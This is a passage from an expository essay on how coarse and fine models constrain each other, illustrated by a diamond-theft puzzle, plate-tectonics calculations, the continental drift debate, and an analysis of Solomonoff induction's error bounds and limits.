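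This view fits the calculations better than Fodor's irreducibility or the claim that levels are only a convenience. It also implies that whether a level is autonomous depends on the question. For example, the temperature and volume of a gas are enough to predict its pressure, but not where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

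## Making models at two levels constrain each other

Someone with a good coarse model can usually ignore the fine one, but the two describe the same world and should not contradict each other. If a coarse model predicted that a dropped ball would bounce above its starting point, we would reject the prediction on physical grounds, however well the model fitted past bounces. This check is much harder when nobody can calculate what the fine model implies.

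### The disappearing diamond

The blog post *How do low level hypotheses constrain high level ones* presents the difficulty as a puzzle. A diamond has disappeared from a museum, and two friends, Alice and Bob, look for the shortest explanation that fits the facts. Their game roughly imitates Solomonoff induction, with English sentences in place of programs. Bob knows of four diamond thieves in the city, so he has four explanations of about the same length. Alice proposes that the diamond spontaneously ceased to exist. Bob protests that objects don't do that, and she replies that they are playing a game, not doing physics.

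The rules allow extra data, so Bob adds the results of every physics experiment. Alice proposes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, explains all the experiments, and that the diamond ceased to exist as an exception to its laws. Bob's best reply is that the Standard Model explains all the experiments and thief 3 took the diamond. His explanation is longer, so Alice wins. Physics doesn't help Bob, because he can't work out from the laws of particles which thief was in the museum.

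A predictor with unlimited computing power would not have this problem. One of its programs would contain the laws of physics and a starting state, and running it would produce the theft. A commenter on the post points out that such a universe is no more complex to describe than one in which the diamond stays put. A universe in which the diamond vanishes needs extra code to interrupt the laws. But Alice and Bob can't run these programs. Bob has to state the theft as an additional fact, although the full program would have produced it without extra code, while Alice can describe her interruption in a few words. The lengths of their sentences therefore don't reliably indicate the lengths of the programs.

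The game also penalises any cause that explains only one fact. In the post's example, the players shorten "a witch caused Henry to fall ill" to "Henry fell ill". They could remove the thief in the same way if the missing diamond were all they had to explain. But a contagious woman who touched two people stays in the explanation, because she accounts for their illnesses as well as her own. A thief would stay too if the data included a broken lock, a disabled alarm and similar burglaries nearby, so adding police records would have helped Bob more than adding physics experiments.

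### Charging for the exception

Alice can say "the diamond" so briefly because Bob already knows which diamond and which night she means. A commenter on *How do low level hypotheses constrain high level ones* argues that a fair description should need as many bits to make this diamond vanish as to make any comparable object vanish, and that it should also specify when. This gives a charge of roughly

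log₂(number of comparable objects × age of the universe / length of the time window).

Suppose there are 10¹² comparable objects, an invented figure, and the diamond disappeared during a particular 12-hour period. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which is about 10¹³ such periods, so identifying both the diamond and the period takes log₂ 10²⁵ ≈ 83 bits.

Another commenter noticed that the theft also has to happen at a particular time, but Bob can use a base rate for that. If thieves take a given museum diamond about once in 1,000 years (also an invented figure), the chance of a theft on a given night is about 1 in 365,000.

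| Explanation | What it has to specify | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond vanished | one object in 10¹², one period in 10¹³ | 83 bits |
| Thief 3 took it | a theft on this night (18.5 bits), one thief in four (2 bits) | 20.5 bits |

Bob now wins by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁸. The exact number of objects matters little. Alice still loses if only the 10,000 finest diamonds in the world's museums count as comparable, which lowers her penalty to 56 bits.

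However, the formula assumes that only one object vanishes in the history of the universe. Alice could propose instead that each object has a 1 in 1,000 chance of vanishing in any year. Her charge would then be 18.5 bits, and she would beat Bob's explanation by the 2 bits he needs to pick out a thief. Answering her requires evidence that objects persist elsewhere. If laboratories kept 20,000 sealed flasks for a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of vanishing, the chance that all of them would survive would be about two in a billion. Things that people lose at home are poor evidence either way, because Alice can count each of them as another vanishing. A limited reasoner can make this repair with only rough counts and a record of how often the law has held.

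### Carrying a conservation law up

Another commenter rejects Alice's hypothesis. The Standard Model implies that energy is conserved, so in a world that obeys it, a diamond has no chance of simply ceasing to exist. Alice and Bob may be unable to derive this from the theory's equations, but the commenter expects anyone who has memorized those equations to know it. Alice's "except" avoids the contradiction only by suspending the Standard Model for this one diamond, so the exception still counts against her hypothesis.

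Conservation of energy is easy to use at a high level because it applies to totals. If the energy in a room falls, we know that energy left the room without knowing where any particle is. A one-carat diamond has a mass of 0.2 g, which is equivalent to 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, or the energy of about 4,300 tonnes of TNT. If the diamond disappears from a museum and the building is still standing, the diamond didn't turn into heat there. Either someone carried it out, or its material is still around in another place or form, such as the 0.7 g or so of carbon dioxide it would produce if it burned.

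This argument doesn't depend on which forces acted on the diamond. *Explanations by Constraint* (Lange 2024) describes a view, held by several philosophers, that constraints explain things because they are "modally stronger" than ordinary laws. Roughly, a constraint would have held even if the ordinary laws had been different. If conservation of energy is a constraint in this sense, Bob can rely on it while knowing very little about the details.

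Other physical limits can help Bob choose between the thieves. One commenter imagines that credible witnesses saw thieves 1, 2 and 4 in a jail across the city when the diamond went missing. Nobody can be in two places at once, so only thief 3 is left, and Bob no longer needs 2 bits to pick him out. Similarly, a thief seen 30 km away ten minutes before the theft would have had to travel at 180 km/h to commit it.

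A limited reasoner can use constraints like these, but they only rule out hypotheses, without ranking the rest. They can also mislead someone whose high-level model leaves out a place where the conserved quantity can go. For example, energy seems to vanish when a tennis ball bounces, unless the model includes heat.

### Adding up the microstates

The most complete repair is to require the probability of each macrostate to equal the total probability of its microstates. If f is the coarse-graining map, the probability of a macrostate A must be

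P(A) = the sum of P(x) over all microstates x with f(x) = A.

In the diamond example, we can treat each microstate as a complete history of every particle involved. "Someone stole it" covers every history in which anyone carries the diamond away by any route, so theft doesn't become less probable just because each detailed version takes longer to describe.

Adding up the weights of the sentences in the game is not enough. If each of Bob's four sentences is 4 bits longer than Alice's, each has a sixteenth of the weight of hers, and together they have only a quarter. The sum has to use the probabilities of the histories, which nobody can calculate.

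A base rate estimates the sum. Each past night in a museum is like a sample from the microstates that fit the description "an ordinary night in a museum", and a theft happened on about 1 in 365,000 of those nights. Predicting a tennis ball's rebound from its past rebounds is the same kind of induction, and both are unreliable when conditions change. For example, the ordinary theft rate doesn't apply to a night when the alarm was off.

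Bob can also check whether his probabilities are consistent. Suppose he thinks the chance of any theft on a given night is 2.7 in a million, but when he judges the four thieves separately, he gives each a chance of one in a million. If they work alone, their chances add up to four in a million, so at least one of his figures is wrong, though he can't tell which from this check.

The requirement also constrains the low-level model. If a physical theory, together with a probability over microstates, implied that museum diamonds vanish every week, we would reject the theory or the probability. Quantum mechanics had to agree with what people already knew about how balls move. The sum applies to probabilities at a single time, while the commuting test applies to the laws that connect one time with the next, so a pair of models can satisfy either condition and fail the other.

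### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The penalty for the exception also follows from a standard method in statistics, so it is not just a rule designed to make Alice lose. Henderson and colleagues' hierarchy of curves and families of curves is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which divides probability first among general theories and then among the specific versions of each.

Suppose one general theory, Line, contains the curves y = a + bx, and another, Quadratic, contains the curves y = a + bx + cx². If a, b and c can each be 0, 1 or 2, there are 9 lines and 27 quadratics. We give each theory a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally among its curves, so each line starts with a probability of 1/18 and each quadratic with 1/54.

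Suppose we measure y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 3 at x = 1. One line fits (1 + 2x), and so do three quadratics (1 + 2x + 0x², 1 + x + x² and 1 + 2x²). The two theories are still equally probable, because 3/54 = 1/18. At x = 2, the line predicts 5, while the quadratics predict 5, 7 and 9. The model as a whole therefore gives 5 a probability of 2/3. If the next measurement is 5, only one curve in each theory still fits, and the probability of Line rises to 75%. If it is 7, Line is ruled out.

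The two theories started with equal probability, but three points in a straight line favoured the simpler one. The quadratic theory's probability was spread over more curves, so less of it fell on the curve that fitted the points. Henderson and colleagues call this effect a Bayesian Ockham's razor, and in their simulations it fades once enough data support a more complex theory.

A well-known objection to preferring the simpler theory goes back to Karl Popper. Every line is also a quadratic with c = 0, so "the curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the curve is a quadratic". Henderson and colleagues reply that a hierarchical model compares two ways of generating curves, not two sets of curves. In our example, a third of the curves in Quadratic are straight. Before we see any data, the probability that the curve is straight is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and the probability that it is a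 quadratic, counting lines as quadratics, is 1. Popper's inequality holds, but data can still make Line more probable than Quadratic.

Alice's hypothesis belongs to a general theory we could call "the Standard Model with one vanishing". With the figures used earlier, this theory has 10²⁵ specific versions, one for each object and time. Even if the theory starts with the same probability as the Standard Model without exceptions, Alice's version gets only 10⁻²⁵ of that probability, which is the same 83-bit penalty as before. But this depends on how we group the hypotheses. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* leaves open what should count as a high-level theory. For example, Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. The mathematics would also allow Alice to treat her hypothesis as a general theory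 with only one version.

General theories can also guide the search for specific ones. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, a general medical theory includes only two kinds of causal link, from behaviours to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. Suppose factory workers often have chest pain that no known disease explains. The general theory rules out a direct link from the work to the pain, so the model may add a new disease between them. Henderson and colleagues also describe a simulation with 16 variables in which a learner found the correct general theory after 20 examples, before it had identified which variables caused which.

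The levels in the medical example, as in curve fitting, differ in generality, not in grain. Neither the general theory nor its specific versions imply anything about the cells in a patient's body. The model does need a probability for each specific theory given the general one, but Henderson and colleagues treat this as a judgement by scientists. The method doesn't require the probability of a disease to equal a sum over states of the patient's cells. Hierarchical Bayesian models can therefore help Bob set his starting probabilities, but they don't connect a theory about thieves to a theory about particles.

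### The speed of a plate

Plate tectonics is a high-level model that geologists can test precisely without deriving it from the physics of rock. If a plate is rigid, any movement of it over the Earth's surface is a rotation about an axis through the Earth's centre. Three numbers describe this rotation: its rate, and the latitude and longitude of the *pole*, the point where the axis meets the surface. A point on the plate moves at

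speed = rotation rate × Earth's radius × sine of the angular distance from the pole,

with the rotation rate in radians. A point at the pole doesn't move, and points 90° away move fastest.

DeMets, Gordon and Argus (2010), in *Geologically current plate motions*, calculated the relative motions of 25 plates that cover 97% of the Earth's surface. They needed 72 numbers, which they fitted to about 2,200 measurements. According to their results, the Pacific and North American plates rotate relative to each other at 0.750° per million years about a pole in Quebec, at 48.9° N, 71.7° W. We can use this to work out how fast the plates slide past each other at a point on the San Andreas fault in California, at 36.0° N, 120.6° W. The difference in longitude happens to be 48.9° as well, so

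cos(angular distance) = sin 48.9° × sin 36.0° + cos 48.9° × cos 36.0° × cos 48.9° = 0.793.

The angular distance is therefore 37.6°, and its sine is 0.610. Since 0.750° is 0.01309 radians, the speed is 0.01309 × 6,371 km × 0.610 = 50.9 km per million years, or 50.9 mm a year.

Satellite positioning gives 49.4 ± 0.3 mm a year for the same point, so the two speeds agree to about 3%. Both figures are for the motion of one whole plate past the other. A satellite receiver right beside the fault could move at a different speed, because the rock there deforms. The instructions for EarthScope's online *NGF Plate Motion Calculator*, which computes such speeds from many published models, include a similar warning about the zones between plates.

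The agreement is good evidence for the model because DeMets and colleagues used no data from the boundary between the Pacific and North American plates. They mainly used the directions of faults in the ocean floor and the rates at which plates separate at mid-ocean ridges. They linked the two plates through others, such as Antarctica and Africa. The ridge rates are also averages over the last 0.78 or 3.16 million years, while satellites have measured plate motions for only a few decades.

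The model does have measurable errors. When we include direction as well as speed, the two estimates for the San Andreas fault differ by 2.6 ± 1.7 mm a year, which is too much to attribute to chance. The model can also be tested without satellites. If three plates are rigid, their relative velocities at the point where they meet must add up to zero. DeMets and colleagues applied this test to six groups of three plates, and two groups failed, one by 14 ± 5 mm a year. They conclude that the plates deform slightly, perhaps because they shrink as they cool, but that treating them as rigid remains extremely useful.

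We can now estimate how far Africa will move in ten million years. *Geologically current motion of 56 plates relative to the no-net-rotation reference frame* (Argus, Gordon and DeMets, 2011) measures plate motions against a frame in which the Earth's surface as a whole does not rotate. In this frame, the plate that carries most of Africa moves about 29 mm a year, or 290 km in ten million years. The uncertainty of about 2.4% in its rotation rate would change that distance by only 7 km.

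A change in the plate's motion could cause a much larger error. For example, the Nazca plate, under the eastern Pacific, is moving towards South America more slowly than it used to. Its speed averaged 14 mm a year more than the satellite figure over the last 3.16 million years, and 7 mm a year more over the last 0.78 million years. An error of 7 mm a year adds up to 70 km over ten million years.

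### Jeffreys's objection to continental drift

For decades, many geologists thought that physics ruled out any such movement. In 1924, the year Alfred Wegener's book on continental drift first appeared in English, the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published *The Earth*, which became a standard textbook. According to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), he gave drift one paragraph in an appendix. He called it "impossible", arguing that a small force can't push a continent across the sea floor, especially against enough resistance to raise mountains.

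Wegener had considered tidal friction as one of the forces that might move the continents. In *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, the geologist Arthur Holmes accepted calculations by Jeffreys and others showing that this force was negligible. It would have to be ten billion times stronger to have the effects claimed for it, and it would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. Holmes concluded that the main forces must come from inside the Earth, rather than that the continents had stayed still. He proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock below the crust.

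The evidence that persuaded most geologists came from the sea floor in the 1960s, and it didn't depend on knowing what force moved the continents. When molten rock rises at a mid-ocean ridge and cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field has reversed many times, so if the sea floor spreads outwards from the ridge, it should have magnetic stripes in alternating directions, with matching patterns on the two sides, which is what surveys found.

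The stripes also show how fast the sea floor is spreading. The most recent lasting reversal was about 0.78 million years ago. If the stripe boundaries from that time are 40 km apart, the two sides have separated at 40/0.78 = 51 mm a year. DeMets and colleagues subtract about 2 km from the distance before dividing, because new sea floor forms over a zone a few kilometres wide, which shifts the boundaries outwards. The corrected rate is 38/0.78 = 49 mm a year.

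Jeffreys was not persuaded. Linda Hall Library notes that he dismissed magnetic studies of rocks as full of errors in his 1959 edition, and that the section on drift was almost unchanged in the 1970 edition.

Creep, the slow flow of a solid under a steady load, explains how continents can move without breaking any law of physics. It is much faster in hot rock than in cold rock. Whether rock behaves as a solid or a liquid also depends on how long the load lasts. Dividing the rock's viscosity by its stiffness gives an estimate of the time at which its behaviour changes. For the mantle, the thick layer of hot rock below the crust, typical values are 10²¹ pascal-seconds and 10¹¹ pascals, which give 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years. The mantle therefore behaves as an elastic solid when an earthquake wave passes through it in seconds, but flows like a very thick liquid over a million years.

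Rock that creeps has no fixed strength that a force must exceed to move it, so even a small force can move a continent slowly. Suppose a plate moves at 50 mm a year over a weak layer 200 km thick, with a viscosity of 10²⁰ pascal-seconds. The drag on each square metre is the viscosity times the speed divided by the thickness, which is about 8 × 10⁵ pascals, or eight times atmospheric pressure. Plate tectonics also removed the need for continents to plough through the sea floor, because the floor moves as part of the plates and sinks back into the mantle at ocean trenches.

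Evidence for this kind of flow existed well before the 1960s. A letter in the *Geological Magazine*, *Strength of the Earth's Crust*, cites Scandinavia, where land pushed down by the weight of an ice sheet is still rising, as an example of the crust's weakness. Jeffreys himself knew that rock creeps. In later work he fitted a law of creep to the fading of earthquake waves and the wobble of the Earth's axis, and argued from it that the mantle could not flow fast enough for drift. Those data covered times from seconds to about a year, so he had to assume that the same law held for millions of years.

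### Deciding which assumption to give up

Continental drift contradicted the laws of physics only when those laws were combined with assumptions about the Earth, such as how strong rock is and which forces act on it. Someone who trusted the laws could therefore reject either drift or one of the assumptions.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this choice depends on the evidence. Suppose someone initially gives drift a probability of 20% and the linking assumptions 90%, treats them as independent, and then learns that they can't both be true. Later, this person hears about the magnetic stripes, which we assume are 1,000 times as probable with drift as without it.

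| Possibility | Before the stripes | After the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Drift is real and a linking assumption is false | 2.4% | 96.2% |
| There is no drift and the linking assumptions are true | 87.8% | 3.5% |
| There is no drift and a linking assumption is false | 9.8% | 0.4% |

At first, the conflict with physics counts mainly against drift, whose probability falls from 20% to 2.4%. After the stripes, it counts against the linking assumptions. This person would still think drift less likely than not only if they had started out more than 99.6% sure of those assumptions. Nobody had good grounds for being that sure about the strength of hot rock over millions of years.

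In the case of Alice's diamond, by contrast, the main linking assumption is that the energy in a room can change only if energy enters or leaves, and one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that this is false. Even if we started by giving the diamond's vanishing the same 20% probability, and then found evidence that favoured it by 1,000 to 1, its final probability would be only about 0.025%.

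The dispute over continental drift included both kinds of assumption. The argument against the tidal mechanism correctly used the conservation of angular momentum. A tidal force strong enough to move continents would quickly slow the Earth's rotation, whatever the rock is like. The argument about the strength of rock extrapolated from short times to very long ones and was wrong. Physics therefore refuted the tidal mechanism, which was one part of the early theory, although the continents had moved.

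A conflict between levels should count against the high-level model if the link to physics is a conservation law or has been tested under the conditions in question. If the link is an extrapolation, and several independent kinds of evidence support the high-level model, the link is more likely to be wrong. The best approach is to test the doubtful assumption separately, as measurements of Scandinavia's rise do for assumptions about the strength of rock. If no calculation rules out the high-level claim, and the only objection is that nobody knows the mechanism, the levels don't yet conflict, and the objection is weak evidence against the claim.

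## Putting a high-level model into Solomonoff induction

A geologist who uses both plate tectonics and the physics of rock has to keep the two consistent. Solomonoff induction avoids this work because all its hypotheses are on one level. Having only one level did not make it less accurate in the harbour example, where the mixture of three programs predicted the tide almost perfectly. But that was one small case, and the three programs included a correct one. A general theorem limits how much worse the full mixture's predictions can be than those of any program, including one that contains a high-level model.

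### The error bound

Suppose that the observations come from a process μ, which gives each string x a probability μ(x). Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes these probabilities. The mixture M includes this program with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x.

Rathmanner and Hutter call this property *dominance*. (Some versions of M add a constant factor, which we can ignore here.)

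We can measure the effect of dominance on prediction by giving a predictor a loss of log₂(1/p) bits whenever it assigned probability p to what happened. The loss is 0 bits for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a coin flip, and about 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,000. The losses over a whole record add up to log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that the predictor gave to the record. By dominance, M's total loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than μ's. Sterkenburg points out that a limit of this kind holds for every sequence, however improbable, and for every program in the mixture, whether or not it is the true one. For example, the total loss of a 1,000-bit program can never be more than 1,000 bits below M's.

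The step from charges to errors uses a standard inequality. If μ gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, and M gives it q, then M's expected extra charge for that bit is at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2. Adding this up over all bits gives

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Rathmanner and Hutter state a limit twice as large, because they count both the error in the probability of a 0 and the equal error in the probability of a 1. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the smaller limit is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. Both limits hold however long the record runs, so the errors have to shrink towards zero.

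The bound does not limit the error at any particular moment. A total of 347 allows about 1,390 errors of 0.5, or 34,700 errors of 0.1, at any time. Suppose a tide alternates for exactly a million looks and then stays low forever because someone has built a dam. Specifying the time of the change adds about 20 bits to the program for this process, which raises the limit by only 7, but M can still be almost certain of the wrong answer when the change comes.

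Even when every observation has been a 1, the probability M assigns to another 1 doesn't rise steadily. After n 1s in a row, M assigns a higher probability to a 0 if a short program can specify n. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a 0 is therefore more probable under M after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

The limit can also greatly overstate the error that remains. In another of their examples, the record is a single complicated image, about a million bits long, repeated forever. The limit on total error is about 347,000, but after one copy M needs only a short program that repeats the earlier bits. Rathmanner and Hutter give a separate bound for future errors, which depends mainly on how much information a program needs beyond the record so far.

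### Completing a silent model

A high-level model can't enter the mixture as it stands, because dominance requires a probability for every whole string. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the difficulty with a coin. "It lands heads 70% of the time" gives a definite probability to any series of flips, but "It lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" only gives a range, such as 25% to 56% for two heads in a row. The second statement is a partial hypothesis that stands for a set of complete ones.

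A tide table is partial in the same way, so someone has to complete it with a rule for the cork. The shortest rule gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities. This adds very little to the program's length but adds 1 bit of log loss for each bit it guesses. A more accurate rule reduces the loss but makes the program longer. The mixture therefore contains infinitely many programs that include the theory of plate tectonics, each with a different completion, and the weight of each depends on the completion as well as on the theory.

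A partial claim can still have a probability, which is the sum of the weights of all the complete hypotheses that make it true. Rathmanner and Hutter do this for "all ravens are black", which doesn't specify the colour of anything else. If the observations come from a computable process that never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that none will ever appear approaches 1. So the probability of a partial claim can rise while a particular complete hypothesis that makes it true loses nearly all its weight.

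### One coarse bit and nine fine bits

Suppose the record comes in blocks of ten bits. The first bit records a coarse fact, such as whether the tide is high, and the other nine record fine details, such as the positions of nine corks. A rule of 100 bits predicts the coarse bit perfectly, and a rule of 9,000 bits predicts all the fine bits. Consider four programs, which contain neither rule, only the coarse rule, only the fine rule, and both. Each program gives equal probabilities to 0 and 1 for any bit its rules don't cover.

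A program's score is its length plus its charges so far. Its weight is proportional to 2^(−score), so a lower score means a higher weight. The lengths below leave out what all four programs share.

| Program | Length | Charge per block | Score after 50 blocks | After 500 | After 1,000 | After 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Coarse rule | 100 | 9 | 550 | 4,600 | 9,100 | 10,900 |
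| Fine rule | 9,000 | 1 | 9,050 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| Both rules | 9,100 | 0 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,100 |

The coarse program takes the lead after 100 blocks. The full program, with both rules, is 9,000 bits longer than the coarse program, so it starts with a weight about 10²⁷⁰⁹ times smaller. But it gains nine bits on the coarse program with every block, so their weights are equal after 1,000 blocks. The change is sudden, with the coarse program's share of their combined weight falling from 99.8% after 999 blocks to 0.2% after 1,001.

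Both programs predict the tide perfectly throughout, so someone who asked only about the tide would not notice the change. As in the harbour, the coarse program loses weight only because it has to guess the details. The calculation treats having no opinion about them as giving equal probabilities, which lowers the program's posterior weight, meaning its weight after the evidence. The coarse claim that the tide will go on alternating keeps a probability of nearly 100% throughout, because both programs imply it.

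How much the coarse program loses by assigning equal probabilities to the details depends on how predictable those details are. If the corks moved at random, no rule could improve on equal probabilities, and the coarse program would keep its lead. If the 9,000-bit rule predicted each fine bit correctly only 90% of the time, and assigned its predictions 90% probability, it would save 0.53 bits on each, or 4.8 bits per block. The full program would then need about 1,880 blocks to catch up.

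The score also counts every bit equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose someone builds a predictor from this table but leaves out the full program, which combines the two rules. After about 1,113 blocks, the program with only the fine rule overtakes the coarse one, since it loses one bit per block instead of nine. The predictor then goes back to guessing the tide, which it had been predicting correctly for about a thousand blocks. This can't happen to Solomonoff induction, because its mixture includes the full program, but it can happen to a flat predictor with a short list of hypotheses.

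### Choosing the data stream

If we give the predictor only the coarse bits, the error bound depends only on the coarse process and not on the corks. With a 100-bit rule, the limit on total error is 35, compared with 3,154 for the full ten-bit blocks. The larger limit covers errors on all ten bits, and the theorem gives no separate limit for errors on the tide.

But someone has to choose the stream. Yudkowsky (2021) raises this problem with the example of sunrises in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, a dialogue between Ashley and Blaine reposted from Arbital. If a programmer has recorded each past sunrise as a 1, predicting the next one is easy. Ashley calls this cheating, because people who go outside see a ball of gold on the horizon, not a giant "1". The programmer did most of the work of finding the pattern by choosing what to record.

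Blaine prefers raw data. When Ashley asks for the probability that Canada will invade the United States, she suggests using a list of the years in which it has and hasn't done so. Blaine wants everything she has ever seen and heard, in case it includes a Canadian warplane she didn't notice. He argues that a reasoner with unlimited computing power never expects to do worse by taking in more evidence, since it could always ignore the extra evidence. He grants that forgetting can help someone with limited computing power.

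Blaine's argument is about what a reasoner expects given its own probabilities, while the error bound is about the process that generates the data. For that process, a coarse stream can have a much better guarantee. Blaine's example shows how large the difference can be. He imagines a baby born with 75 megabytes of innate knowledge about the world. By dominance, the baby can never get more than 75 megabytes ahead of Solomonoff induction. Blaine concludes that after one second of video, Solomonoff induction predicts the vast majority of pixels in the next frame at least as well as the baby does.

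Seventy-five megabytes is 600 million bits, which is only about nine frames of raw video, but the baby's lead doesn't have to come from predicting pixels. Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so the theorem would allow Solomonoff induction to give the right answer half the probability that the baby does, once every four seconds, for a whole lifetime. If these were the moments at which someone came into the room or dropped a cup, Solomonoff induction could predict coarse events worse than the baby for decades. Nothing suggests that this would happen, but the bound doesn't exclude it.

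A coarse stream, by contrast, may leave out something relevant. In the chain that leaves A with probability 0.1 from a₁ and 0.3 from a₂, a predictor given only A and B can't determine which probability applies. If the coarse description is closed, the fine data can be left out safely, because they add nothing once the predictor has learned the coarse process. But checking that the description is closed requires the fine data or a good theory of them.

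Irrelevant detail can change the answer to a coarse question. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss someone who treats all possible proportions of colours among ravens as equally likely. If this person records only "black" and "not black", the probability that the first raven is black is 1/2. If they record "black", "white" and "coloured", it is 1/3. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is 11/12 (92%) with two categories and 11/13 (85%) with three. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, a prior based on program length approximately avoids this problem, which helps anyone who doesn't know in advance which level of detail is best.

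We can also give the machine a high-level model that someone already trusts as an extra input, and measure the length of every program with that input available. In the block example, supplying the coarse rule makes each program that uses it about 100 bits shorter, so the predictor relies on the rule within a few blocks instead of after 100. Supplying a wrong rule does little harm, since a program can ignore the input. But the extra input only changes the programs' initial weights. The coarse program still loses nine bits per block, and the full program still catches up after 1,000 blocks.

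### Answering a coarse question

A flat predictor can answer a coarse question by adding up the probabilities of all the detailed outcomes that count as a "yes", as Bob had to for the theft. In the block example, 2⁹ = 512 different blocks begin with a high tide. Suppose that 1,000 blocks have passed, so the coarse and full programs have equal weight, and high tide is next. The full program gives 100% to one of the 512 blocks, and the coarse program gives 1/512 to each. The mixture therefore gives 50.1% to one block and about 0.1% to each of the other 511. These add up to 100%, so the predictor gives high tide a probability of 100%, even though it gives no single outcome for the corks more than 50.1%.

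The same method works in principle for a tennis ball in front of a webcam. To find the probability that the ball rises above 135 cm, the predictor adds up the probabilities of all the videos in which it does. Even the number of possible single frames has about 20 million digits, but a predictor with unlimited computing power can still do the sum.

The method also covers every kind of coarse question. Rathmanner and Hutter cite a theorem that if the true process is computable, then with probability 1, M's probabilities approach the true ones for all events together, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. So an unlimited predictor doesn't need levels to predict well. Someone still has to supply the coarse-graining map, which specifies which videos count as a "yes". Whether anyone could find that map by studying the programs is a separate problem.

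### The defence of the ideal

Nobody has unlimited computing power, so these results matter in practice only if Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it as a "gold standard", Solomonoff's own phrase. They compare it to perfect chess. A player could choose the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so chess programs search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest. They also compare it to quantum electrodynamics, an example closer to the subject of levels. Quantum electrodynamics can in theory predict essentially any chemical process, but the calculations are nearly always too hard, so chemists use approximations, and nobody counts this against the theory.

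Solomonoff induction is further out of reach than either of these, because no finite amount of computing is enough. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this makes little practical difference, since people have to approximate in both cases. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Blaine adds that an impractical solution can still remove confusion, as happened with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could ever play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a fast enough machine could play perfectly. People then knew what they were trying to compute, though a computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

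A reader of the dialogue, gjm, objects that Shannon did more than this. Shannon's perfect method needs a finite amount of computing, and a version that looks only a few moves ahead could already have beaten some beginners. gjm argues that a cut-down version of Solomonoff induction large enough to be useful would need more computing than the observable universe could have done so far. This seriously weakens the comparison. A shallow search plays chess poorly, but we can improve it step by step. The approximations to Solomonoff induction come with no measure of how far they are from the ideal.

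### Whether anyone could follow it

Sterkenburg's more basic objection starts from two demands Hilary Putnam made in 1963. A universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. No method can meet both, because every computable rule fails on some computable sequence.

Solomonoff's approach is meant to avoid this by admitting more hypotheses, including programs that may stop printing. The mixture's probabilities for whole strings then belong to the same class as its hypotheses, but its predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities, don't. If we enlarge the class again to include these predictions, the same kind of argument applies to the larger class and to every further enlargement.

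To use the method anyway, someone would have to stop the calculation at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails on some computable pattern. If no program could decide this, no one could carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg notes that if we drop the requirement of computability, a plain mixture of all computable processes would be simpler and just as reliable.

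### What simplicity contributes

Defenders often present the theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts this, because the guarantee depends on dominance, and dominance holds in any mixture that gives the true process some positive weight w. The bound is then (ln 2 / 2) × log₂(1/w). If a 1,000-bit model were true, someone who had given it a starting weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ would have a bound of 17 instead of 347. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the same family of predictors results even if the machine's random input comes from something other than a fair coin, in which case shorter programs need not get more weight.

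Rathmanner and Hutter say that any other reasonable prior gives about the same bounds or weaker ones. The two positions are compatible. A computable prior that gives a 1,000-bit model a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ must contain roughly 950 bits of information about which models to favour, because otherwise we could use the prior to write a shorter program for the model. So a prior can do much better than one based on length, but only by including real knowledge. A geologist who favours plate tectonics from the start has such a prior, built from evidence about rocks and the sea floor.

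### Approximations that disagree

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the influence of the choice of machine fades as the record gets longer. They suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge at the beginning of the record, so that it is long from the start. This argument is reasonable for the ideal predictor, though slightly too strong as they state it. Sterkenburg notes that for any two machines, there are some sequences on which the two predictors never agree.

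He also reports another philosopher's dilemma for the theory's defenders. When critics object that the predictions depend on the machine, defenders answer that the predictions converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the predictions, defenders answer that people can use approximations. But computable approximations don't have to converge with one another, so defenders can't rely on both answers together.

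The block example shows how this could happen. Suppose the four programs in the table are the only ones that matter, and two people approximate the mixture by limiting program length, one to 9,050 bits and the other to 9,200. Both predict the tide well for roughly the first thousand blocks. Then the first person's predictor, which excludes the full program, switches to the program with only the fine rule and guesses the tide from then on. The second person's predictor is right every time. The two will never agree, even though they see the same data and differ only in a length limit that neither had any special reason to choose.

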